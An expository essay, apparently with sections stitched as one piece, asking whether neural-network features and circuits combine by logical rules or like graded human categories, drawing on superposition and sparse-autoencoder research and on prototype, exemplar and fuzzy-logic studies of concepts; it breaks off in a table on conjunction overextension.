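# Do features and circuits in neural networks combine by logical rules or as graded similarity categories?

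## Features, circuits and four senses of combination

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its output by breaking the network into parts that people can understand. Most work with features, which are properties of the input such as "written in French" or "yellow", and circuits, which are groups of connected features or components that together carry out a task. Much of this work assumes that someone who understands the parts can predict what a combination of them will do. Students of human concepts once assumed something similar about categories, but from the 1970s on, psychologists found that categories have better and worse members, and that such categories do not combine by the rules of classical logic. Whether a network's features combine by logical rules or more like human categories is several separate questions.

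### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation vector. One can picture this vector as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A single number in the list often has no meaning that a person could name. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron (one entry in such a list) in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

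Directions in the space look more promising than single entries. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, vectors that stand for single words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built observations of this kind into a hypothesis with two parts. Decomposability means that one can describe activations in terms of features whose meaning does not depend on which other features are present. Linearity means that each feature has its own direction, and that features present together simply add. In symbols:

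$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $b$ a constant offset, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$ (a vector of length one), and $f_i$ the feature's activation, a number that is zero when the feature is absent and grows with how strongly it is present. The claim that activations have this form is the linear representation hypothesis. Only the last step, from feature values to vector, has to be linear. Working out from the text whether a feature is present may take any amount of nonlinear computation. Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect the last step to be linear. A neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature with that sum alone if the feature has a direction.

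The meaning of "feature" is not settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They tentatively used the third. The first struck them as too loose, because "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. "Yellow shovel" is similarly unclear, since a network might build it from "yellow" and "shovel" or store it as a feature in its own right. The most useful definition leaves this question open: a feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, whether or not anyone has found it.

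There is a problem of space. A vector with $n$ entries has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably keeps track of far more properties than that. Superposition is the proposed way out: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are nearly perpendicular. High-dimensional spaces have room for exponentially many of those. The price is interference. Anyone who reads off feature $i$ by projecting the vector onto its direction gets

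$$d_i \cdot (x - b) = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The first term is the intended value. The rest is cross-talk from every other feature that is present and whose direction overlaps with $d_i$.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart, so any two have a cosine similarity of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. When one feature is present, the other two read as negative, and setting negative readings to zero removes this error. When two are present at equal strength, each reads at half its true value. When all three are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the vector is the same as when no feature is present. The scheme works as long as features rarely occur together, so combinations are the place to look for errors.

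In the informal note *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) describes the conflict in general terms. Four on-off units have sixteen possible patterns. A network can use them to represent four features that occur in any combination, or sixteen coloured shapes treated as unrelated items, which need a nonlinear step to read back. It can't do both fully, but it can mix the two when most features are absent most of the time, because many combinations then never occur and their patterns are free for other uses.

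### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

In a trained network nobody knows the directions $d_i$ in advance, so researchers estimate them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units out of a great many. Its encoder turns an activation vector into unit activations, and its decoder turns those back into a vector:

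$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

$W_e$ and $W_d$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ while penalising the sum of the activations, which leaves most of them at zero on any given input. The columns of $W_d$ are the estimated directions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of up to 131,072 units on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind today's language models). The layer they studied had 512 neurons.

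Many authors, including Bricken and colleagues, also call the units of an SAE "features". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) uses two separate terms. A feature belongs to the network under study, while a latent is one learned unit of the SAE and may or may not match a feature. The active set of a word or phrase is the set of latents whose activation on it is above zero. The decoder is a plain weighted sum, but the encoder has a cut-off, so a latent that falls just short of the cut-off is left out of the active set.

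A circuit describes how a network gets from what it represents at one point, described by features and latents, to what it represents at another. *Circuits*, a chapter of an online textbook (Tsugrii, 2025), defines a circuit as a subnetwork that performs an identifiable computation. Its example is indirect object identification in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which has to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To explain such a circuit, researchers name the parts involved and claim that together they produce the answer, so the explanation depends on some view of how parts combine.

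### Concepts, and wholes that follow from their parts

The contrast between rules and similarity comes from two accounts of human concepts, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on concepts. On the classical view, a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that are each necessary and jointly sufficient. For example, someone is a bachelor exactly when he is unmarried AND a man. Complex categories combine simpler ones with AND, OR and NOT, and a thing either belongs to a category or doesn't.

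On the prototype view, a thing belongs to a category when it has enough of the category's typical properties, and no single property has to be essential. Some members are therefore better examples than others. For instance, people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and classify them as fruit more quickly.

The principle of compositionality is separate from both. Its traditional form, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), is a claim about language: the meanings of the parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* gives a stricter definition, under which the meaning of the whole depends *only* on the structure and the parts. This rules out direct influence from the rest of the conversation, the speaker's intentions or the surroundings. A language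 model can't meet this standard at the level of single activations, because it is designed so that the vector at "shovel" incorporates the words before it. Researchers who test for composition therefore keep the context constant. Bolik and colleagues, for instance, place every phrase in the same short sentence frame.

### Four questions about a yellow shovel

People use "combination" for at least four different claims about a phrase like "yellow shovel", and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

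1. Is the vector for the phrase the sum of the vectors for its parts?
2. Does the phrase activate the union of the latents that its parts activate?
3. Do the effects of those latents on the model's output add up?
4. Does belonging to the category of yellow shovels follow from being yellow and being a shovel?

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, use the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's definition, by which a representation treats conjunction as superposition if the vector for "A and B" equals the vector for A plus the vector for B. They tested this on an image network with pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. The sum of the first two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the third. Across ten further examples, the match was better than the baseline in the network's vectors but not in the raw pixels. They also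 report that "elephant" plus "pink ball" minus "ball" comes close to "pink elephant", a result nearer to the shovel case. These demonstrations are small, and their measure, cosine similarity, compares directions and ignores length, so it cannot distinguish a sum from an average.

Even a perfect sum of features doesn't record which property belongs to which object. Addition ignores order, so a yellow shovel beside a red bucket and a red shovel beside a yellow bucket would have the same total of "yellow", "red", "shovel" and "bucket". Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition*, warn that researchers who look only for vectors with a meaning of their own may miss the relations between features. For example, a network might mark which property goes with which object using ID vectors, which work as references and correspond to nothing in the input.

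Bolik and colleagues state the expectation that the active set of "yellow shovel" should keep the shovel latents and gain the yellow ones, because a yellow shovel is no less of a shovel. Other researchers rely on the same idea when they match latents to labels. For example, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) allows for a single "yellow" latent shared by "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat", with separate latents for the body parts.

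Even when the vector for a combination is the sum of the vectors for its parts, the latents may not combine in the same way, because the encoder has a cut-off. Shi and colleagues give an extreme example that stores two features in one number, the first as $+1$ and the second as $-1$, and reads them back with a ReLU on each side. Each feature is recovered perfectly when it occurs alone. But if the features are "yellow" and "shovel", the vector for a yellow shovel is exactly the sum of its parts, $1 - 1 = 0$, so both features read as absent and no latent is active.

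With the question about effects the subject moves from what is present to what it does. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, ask whether someone who knows the effect of each latent separately can predict their joint effect by summing. They point out that the linear decoder doesn't settle this, since everything the network computes afterwards can make effects reinforce or suppress one another. Let $g$ be some measure of the output, such as the score of a particular next word, with the contributions in brackets left in and the others removed. The interaction between the two latents is

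$$g(\text{yellow, shovel}) - g(\text{yellow}) - g(\text{shovel}) + g(\text{neither})$$

and effects are additive when this is zero. Ma and colleagues prove that it is zero for every pair if the rest of the network amounts to a weighted sum plus a constant. One later neuron is enough to break the condition. Suppose it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_{\text{yellow}} + f_{\text{shovel}} - 1)$, with each activation either 0 or 1. Either latent alone leaves it at zero, both together bring it to one, and the sum of the separate effects predicts nothing at all.

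Membership concerns which things fall under a category, so we can study it without looking inside a network. The classical answer looks right for yellow shovels, since anything that is both yellow and a shovel is a yellow shovel. The standard hard case for prototypes is the pet fish. People think of pet fish as brightly coloured, though that property comes from neither the prototype of a pet nor the prototype of a fish. The example shows that what is *typical* of a combination may not follow from its parts. It doesn't settle whether *membership* does, since a pet fish is still both a pet and a fish.

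A network can also judge category membership correctly without any composition in its vectors. Olah describes a code, borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, with a separate neuron for every pair of shape and colour. Such a network could sort coloured shapes without error, and a linear probe (a weighted sum fitted to detect one property) would find "red" in it. Olah thinks the code still has no "red" feature, only one feature for red circles, another for red squares, and so on.

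### Why "rules or similarity" is not one choice

The contrast between logical rules and graded similarity conflates two independent questions, whether values come in degrees and whether the parts determine the whole. In fuzzy logic, truth comes in degrees between 0 and 1, and the degrees of the parts strictly determine the degree of the whole. In its best-known version, the degree of "A and B" is the smaller of the two degrees, so something that is yellow to degree 0.7 and a shovel to degree 0.9 is a yellow shovel to degree 0.7.

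Addition is also compositional, but it isn't Boolean. A sum of 1 can come from one part at full strength with the other absent, or from both at half strength, whereas a Boolean AND is true only when both parts are present. Thorpe's code with one neuron per pair is Boolean but not compositional. Every value in it is yes or no, but nobody could work out the pattern for a yellow shovel from the patterns for yellow buckets and red shovels.

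Ordinary neurons combine graded similarity with fixed rules. Elhage and colleagues note that a neuron whose weights form a template fires more strongly the better the input fits that template. Its activation is a similarity score computed by fixed arithmetic. So graded activations don't count against composition, and finding that effects add is not evidence that a network applies logical rules.

### What explaining and steering depend on

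These distinctions matter in practice because people use features in groups. Bricken and colleagues say a good decomposition would let researchers work out how much a feature contributes to an output, monitor a network for a particular feature, and steer the network, which means changing its behaviour in predictable ways by changing feature values. An explanation that lists six latents behind an answer, or an intervention that turns up two at once, relies on more than researchers learned by studying each latent alone.

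According to *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), practitioners usually find latents by how their activations vary with a behaviour, then use them to intervene on that behaviour. But even for a single latent, a discovery score only gives a ranking and doesn't predict how much a given edit will change the output. Shi and colleagues also separate detection from intervention in their six-level scale of claims about features. The claim that a decoder can read a feature from the activations is near the bottom. The fifth level is the claim that changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and steering requires at least this level.

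Summing separate effects also requires each latent to have a stable effect. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same active latent in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's output scores. Few latents pushed the output in one consistent direction. Someone who tests a "formal tone" latent and a "French" latent on a handful of prompts, then turns up both on a new prompt, therefore assumes both that each effect will carry over and that the two effects will add.

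## How graded categories work

Early laboratory researchers assumed the classical view of categories. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Jerome Bruner and his successors built artificial categories from logical rules, such as "all red triangles", and measured how quickly people worked out the rule. These experiments can't show whether everyday categories have rules, because the experimenters made up the rules themselves. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, studied categories that people already had, such as furniture, fruit and birds.

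### Better and worse examples

Rosch argued in *On the internal structure of perceptual and semantic categories* (1973) that some members of a category are closer to its clearest cases than others. She thought that the clearest cases of colours and simple shapes stand out to the eye before anyone learns the category. The clearest cases of fruit and furniture don't stand out in this way, but these categories also have better and worse members.

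Rosch asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well each item fitted their "idea or image" of what the category name means. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) gives the full instructions for a similar set of ratings. They explain that some reds are redder than others, and that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so, regardless of which one a person would rather own. For another 1975 paper, Rosch had 200 American students rate about 60 items as examples of furniture. Chair and sofa ranked highest, lamp ranked 31st and telephone 60th. Researchers still use such ratings, and have recently used them to test language models.

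The ratings also predict performance on tasks that don't mention typicality. People classify typical members of a category, such as apples for fruit, faster than atypical ones. After seeing the word "furniture", they also recognize that "chair" and "chair" are the same word faster than they do for "stove" and "stove".

The bottom of the scale is ambiguous, however, because a rating of 7 meant that an item fitted the idea very poorly "or is not a member at all". Averaging also makes people look more alike than they are. Mean ratings hardly change from one large group to another, even when two people in the same group rank the items quite differently.

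### What makes an example good

Rosch and Carolyn Mervis drew on an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to explain why people judge a chair to be a better example of furniture than a telephone. Wittgenstein suggested that the things a word covers may resemble one another as relatives do, with many overlapping similarities but nothing that all of them share.

They then measured family resemblance. Four hundred students listed attributes for 120 items, 20 from each of six categories, with a minute and a half for each item. They weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, and scored each item by adding up the weights of its attributes. For example, "you eat it" adds 20 to the score of every fruit on the list, while an attribute that only coconuts have adds 1 to the coconut's score.

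Ranking the items by this score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by typicality, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Four of the six categories had only one attribute common to all 20 items, and the other two had none. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had 2. Rosch and Mervis suspect that people insist a category has common elements, even when they can't name any, because they are thinking of the best examples.

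These correlations don't establish that overlap causes typicality, so Rosch and Mervis also made up artificial categories. Thirty students learned to sort strings of letters into two categories of six strings each. In one design the strings formed a chain (JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB and so on), each losing one letter and gaining another, so that no letter occurred in all six. Strings in the middle of the chain shared the most letters with the others. While learning, students made an average of 2.8 errors on the middle strings and 5.5 on the end strings. After practice they sorted the middle strings in 560 milliseconds and the end strings in 692, and they ranked the middle ones as better examples. A control category, in which every string overlapped equally with the rest, showed no significant differences between strings on these measures.

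Overlap with a rival category has the opposite effect. Errors rose from 7.1 on the control strings that shared the least letter overlap with the other category to 12.6 on those that shared the most.

Family resemblance also predicts typicality in categories whose members have many attributes in common. Rosch and Mervis repeated the measurement with pictures of everyday objects from such categories, including cars, chairs and lamps, and the scores still correlated with typicality (0.94 for cars, 0.69 for lamps). They also wanted to show that adding up separate attributes, without any interactions between them, is enough to explain why some members are better examples of a category than others. Their score is therefore additive, although the typicality it predicts is graded.

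### Disagreement at the edges

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked people which items they include in a category. Ratings of typicality, or how good an example something is, don't directly measure this. Thirty Princeton students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, then made all the decisions again some weeks later. Another 24 students rated typicality.

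The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about bookends, and individuals often changed their answers about such borderline items between sessions. The Pressbooks textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* reports a rate of change of up to 22 percent for these items.

McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear boundary between members and non-members. Disagreement between people doesn't prove this, since each person could have a sharp boundary in a slightly different place. Changes of mind are better evidence, but people could change their minds either because they think of bookends as furniture to some degree or because they apply a yes-or-no boundary that shifts a little from day to day.

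### A score and a threshold

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, proposes a mechanism for both typicality and borderline cases. In his account, a prototype is a list of weighted attributes that describes an average or idealised member of a category. People measure how similar an item is to this description, then compare the result with a threshold. The prototype need not match any real thing. Smith and Medin (1981) make the same point about summary representations in general, which represent a whole category without describing any one member.

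In its simplest form the mechanism is a weighted sum:

$$S(x) = \sum_i w_i\, a_i(x), \qquad x \text{ belongs if } S(x) \ge \theta$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is 1 if item $x$ has attribute $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ is that attribute's weight, and $\theta$ is the threshold. Suppose the category is "bird" and its prototype has feathers (weight 3), flies (3), sings (2) and is small (2).

| Animal | Attributes it has | Score | Score with feathers at 8 |
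|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | feathers, flies, sings, small | 10 | 15 |
| Penguin | feathers | 3 | 8 |
| Bat | flies, small | 5 | 5 |

With the original weights, a bat is more similar to the bird prototype than a penguin is, so any threshold low enough to include the penguin also includes the bat.

Changing the weights fixes this. If feathers count for 8, no featherless animal can score more than 7, and a threshold of 8 amounts to the rule that a bird is anything with feathers. Robins still score far above penguins, so typicality stays graded although membership is now all or nothing. Nobody could tell from the gradient alone that the sum implements a definition. Hampton makes a related point about real categories, which is that if a category's attributes go together so reliably that borderline cases never arise, people may be able to define it (birds as "feathered bipeds", for instance) even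 though they represent it with a prototype.

The threshold also accounts for changes of mind. If the score or the threshold varies slightly from one occasion to the next, items far from the threshold get the same answer every time and items near it don't. The chance of a "yes" should then rise along an S-shaped curve as typicality increases:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S(x) - \theta}{\sigma}\right)$$

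where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the size of the variation. Hampton fitted a curve of this shape to McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, using 482 items from 17 categories and their average typicality ratings in place of $S$. After a correction for differences between the category lists, typicality accounted for about 86% of the variance in how often people said yes. On his curve, an item two points above the threshold on the ten-point typicality scale gets a "yes" from about 87% of people, and an item two points below it from about 13%.

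Some of this fit comes from easy items in the lists, such as "car" under animals, which are both atypical and obviously not members. Hampton therefore repeated the analysis with only the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people had accepted as members. The correlation between predicted and actual answers was still 0.85.

### Where typicality and membership come apart

Typicality is how good an example of a category something is, while membership is whether it belongs at all. A penguin is an atypical bird but still fully a bird. In an example Hampton discusses, a grandmother need only be female and the parent of a parent, but white hair, a rocking chair and home-baked cookies make her a typical one.

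If one similarity score determines both typicality and membership, an item with higher typicality should never be less likely to count as a member. Hampton found 36 items that fell far from the curve relating the two. Fewer people accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish than the typicality ratings predicted. They are like the bat in the table, which resembles a bird but isn't one. More people accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit than their typicality ratings predicted. Hampton attributes these exceptions to people giving more weight to appearance when they rate typicality, and more weight to what a thing really is when they decide whether it belongs. Other exceptions are less informative about categories. Sea anemones probably received low typicality ratings as animals because they are unfamiliar, and orange juice received high ones as fruit because people associate the two.

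The psychologist Lance Rips tried to separate typicality from membership by asking people to imagine a round object halfway in size between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. Averaged over several such questions, people put the object in the more variable category (here, pizza) 63% of the time, but judged it more similar to the fixed one (the quarter) 69% of the time. Hampton replies that the two categories can have different thresholds for membership. An object with a similarity of 0.6 to quarters and 0.5 to pizzas still counts as a pizza if the threshold is 0.9 for quarters and 0.4 for pizzas.

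Other cases suggest that people look past similarity when they stop to think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon. Most people, including children, still consider it a dog. But in an earlier experiment by Hampton, people read about two zebras whose offspring looked and behaved just like a horse because of a special diet. Only a third thought the offspring was really a zebra.

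Hampton accommodates both results by treating parentage as one more attribute, with a weight that varies with the person and the purpose. This makes prototype theory harder to refute, since almost any set of yes-or-no judgments will fit some choice of attributes and weights. The theory makes a risky prediction only when the same weights must explain both these judgments and typicality, and they don't explain both for whales.

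### Remembered examples instead of a summary

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people may not need a summary of a category at all. On their view, which Robert Nosofsky later developed into a more general model, people remember individual examples (exemplars) and compare a new item with each of them. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

$$d(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\,|x_i - y_i|, \qquad s(x,y) = e^{-c\,d(x,y)}$$

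The weights $w_i$ reflect how much attention each attribute gets, and $c$ sets how steeply similarity drops. The probability of putting $x$ in category $A$ is its total similarity to the remembered members of $A$, divided by its total similarity to everything remembered from all the categories in question:

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{y \in A} s(x,y)}{\sum_{\text{all } y} s(x,y)}$$

Exemplar models predict typicality effects too, because a typical item lies close to many remembered ones. Rosch's ratings therefore can't show whether people store a prototype. The two accounts differ in how attributes combine. In the weighted sum, losing an attribute always lowers the score by the same amount. In the exemplar formula, attributes interact, because each mismatch multiplies similarity by some fraction and so lowers it by an amount that depends on how similar the items are in other respects.

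This matters most for categories that no weighted sum can capture. Suppose one category contains things that are either both large and red or neither, and another contains things that are exactly one of the two. Half the members of each category are large and half are red, so the categories have identical averages and a prototype can't be used to tell them apart. Changing the weights or the threshold doesn't help. But suppose someone remembers one example of each of the four kinds, and each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by a quarter. A new large red thing then has a similarity of $1 + \tfrac{1}{16}$ to its own category and $\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}$ to the other, which gives a 68% chance of a correct answer. That chance approaches 100% as the multiplier approaches zero.

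The models also make different predictions about categories whose average member is rare. Rips and a colleague showed people graphs of mixed populations, such as one of schoolchildren and their fathers. Participants judged a person of average height to be more typical of the group than someone as tall as a typical child or a typical father, but less likely to belong to it. An exemplar model predicts the likelihood judgments, since few members are near the average height. As Hampton notes, it doesn't predict the typicality judgments, which followed distance from the average.

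Experiments haven't settled whether people rely on exemplars or prototypes. Medin and Schaffer's own results favoured exemplars over a class of models that included prototypes, but later work on learning dot patterns found that people relied more on prototypes. Researchers also disagree about whether people move from exemplars to prototypes as they gain experience, or the reverse.

### Better and worse odd numbers

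Many psychologists took graded ratings as a sign that membership itself comes in degrees. *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) tested this inference on categories whose membership was already known to be all-or-none. These were odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure, and they were used alongside sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable. A whole number is odd if dividing it by two leaves a remainder of one, regardless of its other properties.

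People rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though the category is well defined. They rated 3 much higher than 447, for example. In a second experiment, people were faster to confirm membership for better examples of well-defined categories, just as they were for fruit. When asked directly in a third experiment, people said that being an odd number was not a matter of degree, but they then gave odd numbers graded ratings anyway.

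So the ratings would have looked graded whether or not "fruit" had a definition, which means they aren't evidence that it has none. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, conclude that prototype structure has no implications for whether people represent membership as graded. The odd-number result removes one argument against definitions, but it doesn't show that "fruit" has one.

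One response is to divide each concept into two parts. A core determines people's considered judgments and how concepts combine, as in "pet fish", while a separate set of typical properties helps people identify examples quickly. For "odd number", the core would be the rule about remainders, and the typical properties might include being small and familiar. This explains the ratings, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a difficulty with extending it to other concepts. If the core of "fruit" is also a definition, someone has to find that definition, and philosophers have had little success defining ordinary concepts.

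Hampton instead limits the scope of prototype theory. He excludes "prime number" because its defining property holds by stipulation or proof, whereas people learn from observation that birds have feathers. The theory still covers most everyday concepts. Rosch and Mervis can also accept the odd-number result, because they had already written that family resemblance applies whether or not a category has formal membership criteria. Their evidence against definitions then has to come from the attribute lists, in which almost no attribute was true of every member of a category. Those lists contain only what students thought of in 90 seconds, so a defining property that rarely comes to mind could be missing from them.

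The objection applies less to McCloskey and Glucksberg's findings, because their participants decided whether items belonged to a category. Someone unsure whether a long number is odd can check the last digit, but there is no comparable check for whether bookends are furniture.

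## Combining degrees of membership

If bookends belong to the category of furniture only to some degree, then AND, OR and NOT need rules that work on degrees. The simplest kind of rule calculates an item's degree of membership in "A and B" using only its degrees of membership in A and in B. For example, if a goldfish is a pet to degree 0.7 and a fish to degree 0.8, those two numbers are enough to calculate the degree to which it is a pet fish.

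### Zadeh's rules

The engineer Lotfi Zadeh published rules of this kind in 1965. Douven (2021), in *Fuzzy concept combination*, gives formal definitions. With $\mu_A$ for an item's degree of membership in $A$, the minimum rule for AND, the maximum rule for OR and the rule for NOT are:

$$\mu_{A \text{ and } B} = \min(\mu_A, \mu_B), \qquad \mu_{A \text{ or } B} = \max(\mu_A, \mu_B), \qquad \mu_{\text{not } A} = 1 - \mu_A$$

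Zadeh proposed a second version that treats degrees like the probabilities of independent events. It uses the product $\mu_A \mu_B$ for AND and $\mu_A + \mu_B - \mu_A \mu_B$ for OR. When every degree is 0 or 1, both versions reduce to the ordinary rules of logic, so fuzzy logic extends classical logic to borderline cases.

The rules work reasonably well for unrelated statements. Hampton's *The combination of prototype concepts* describes a 1977 study by the psychologist Gregg Oden, who asked people how true they found sentences such as "A penguin is a bird and a tomato is a fruit". Oden could predict their answers by applying a fuzzy rule for AND to their judgments of the two halves. Problems arise when both categories apply to the same thing.

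### Striped apples

In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith used fuzzy logic to argue against prototype theory. They assumed that an item's degree of membership in a category is how well it matches the category's prototype. By the minimum rule, an item's degree in "striped apple" is the smaller of its degrees in "striped" and "apple", so nothing can be a better striped apple than it is an apple. But an apple covered in stripes is an excellent striped apple and a rather poor apple, because ordinary apples don't look like that. The product rule fails in the same way, since multiplying a degree by a number between 0 and 1 can't make it larger.

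The apple example rests on intuition, but later experiments support it. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) cites work by Smith, Osherson and others which found that an object can be a better example of a modified category, such as "red apple", than of the plain category "apple".

Osherson and Smith also tried the rules on contradictions. If an object is an apple to degree 0.5, it is also "not an apple" to degree 0.5, so the minimum rule makes it "an apple that is not an apple" to degree 0.5. Logic requires 0 for any object. The rules also give 0.5 for "either an apple or not an apple", where logic requires 1. The product version gives 0.25 and 0.75, which are closer but still wrong.

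A better rule for AND can't fix this. For the same object, "an apple and an apple" should have degree 0.5, because it means the same as "an apple", while "an apple that is not an apple" should have degree 0. But both phrases combine 0.5 with 0.5, so any rule that uses only those two numbers must give both phrases the same degree. A defender of such rules must either reject the expected degree for one of the phrases or change the rule for NOT.

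Osherson and Smith concluded that categories combine through their defining cores rather than their prototypes. This doesn't follow from their argument, because it tests prototype theory together with fuzzy logic, and either could be wrong.

### A goldfish with three numbers

Osherson and Smith's best-known example was the guppy, a poor example of a pet and of a fish but a good example of a pet fish. Suppose people rate a goldfish 0.7 as a pet, 0.8 as a fish and 0.9 as a pet fish. The usual rules for combining the first two ratings would give it at most 0.7 as a pet fish.

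| Rule for AND | Predicted degree as a pet fish |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.56 |
| Average of the two | 0.75 |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 0.75 |

No kind of average can reach 0.9, because an average always lies between its inputs and the larger input is 0.8.

The goldfish example alone doesn't rule out every rule. Taking the fifth root of the product of the two degrees gives 0.89, and this rule agrees with ordinary logic when each degree is 0 or 1. But it would give 0.89 to anything with degrees of 0.7 and 0.8, including an activity that is a sport to degree 0.7 and a game to degree 0.8. Hampton reports that pairs of categories with many members in common, such as sports and games, show little or no increase of this kind, while the increase can be large for pairs with few members in common, such as pets and fish. He credits Osherson and Smith with showing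 that no general fuzzy function can deal with conjunction for this reason.

So the calculation needs information about the two categories beyond one item's degree of membership in each. "Pet fish" could still be compositional, because the missing information could come from the parts, for example from what people know about pets and fish in general. Similarly, even if the activations of a "pet" feature and a "fish" feature in a neural network don't predict the activation of a "pet fish" feature, the network may still build its representation of pet fish from those two features and others.

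### Sports which are also games

Osherson and Smith's examples of apples and guppies concern typicality. In experiments on conjunctions published in 1988, James Hampton tested whether people also break the rules when they decide what belongs to a category.

Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, describes an experiment in which 36 people judged whether each of 43 recreational activities was a sport, and whether it was a game. Four weeks later they judged the same activities as "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". If people understood these phrases as logical conjunctions, they would accept only activities that they had accepted as both sports and games. They also accepted 25% of the activities that they had called games but not sports, and 54% of those that they had called sports but not games. Hampton calls this overextension. His usual example is chess, which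 people may reject as a sport but later accept as a sport which is a game.

The opposite inconsistency, in which people rejected an activity from the conjunction after accepting it in both parts, occurred only 11% of the time. People could have produced this difference by tending to say yes to about half the items on any list, so Hampton added items to raise the expected share of yes answers in the conjunction from 25% to 50%. The rate of overextension didn't change. He found the same effect with six other pairs of categories, including pets which are birds and dwellings which are buildings. *Overextension in Verb Conjunctions* (2015) extends the finding from nouns to verbs.

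In most cases an item's degree of membership in the conjunction lay between its degrees in the two parts, and the geometric mean predicted it well. If chess is a game to degree 0.9 and a sport to degree 0.4, the minimum rule gives 0.4, while the geometric mean gives 0.6 because the high degree partly makes up for the low one. For the six other pairs, Hampton found that the ratings of the parts and their product together accounted for an average of 93% of the variation in conjunction ratings.

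Overextension therefore refutes the minimum rule, but not the general idea of calculating membership in the combined category from the degrees of membership in the two categories. Hampton also found that one category counted for more than the other in most pairs, which is harder to fit into a general rule. Judgments of both "sports which are games" and "games which are sports" depended more on how much an activity was a sport than on how much it was a game. The sizes of the categories didn't predict which one would dominate. Word order also had an effect, so people didn't treat "weapons which are tools" as equivalent to "tools which are weapons". An equation with adjustable weights can fit any one pair, but the two degrees of membership don't determine the weights.

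### Could the method explain it?

In *Why Are Conjunctive Categories Overextended?*, Chater, Lyon and Myers (1990) objected to Hampton's rating scale. It ran from −3 to +3, with positive numbers for members and negative for non-members, so nobody could rate a non-member as more typical than a member. Someone who thinks a tomato looks like a typical vegetable but is really a fruit couldn't record both opinions. The scale might also have encouraged people to decide membership by similarity.

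People also change their minds about borderline items, which will produce some apparent overextensions. Chater and colleagues worked out a check for this. If people always combine categories with a strict AND, but some of their judgments about the parts vary from week to week, they should on average accept as many items in the conjunction as they had accepted in both parts. Wrongful inclusions and wrongful exclusions should therefore balance.

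They didn't balance in any of the first three experiments. Each condition had only eight students, who judged 16 items for each of six pairs of categories.

| What people judged in the second session | Wrongly included | Wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|
| The conjunction, on Hampton's scale | 15.6% | 2.9% |
| The conjunction, yes or no only | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| The conjunction, with "just an A" and "just a B" as further options | 10.0% | 3.4% |
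| Each category again, combined by the researchers with AND | 5.4% | 4.2% |

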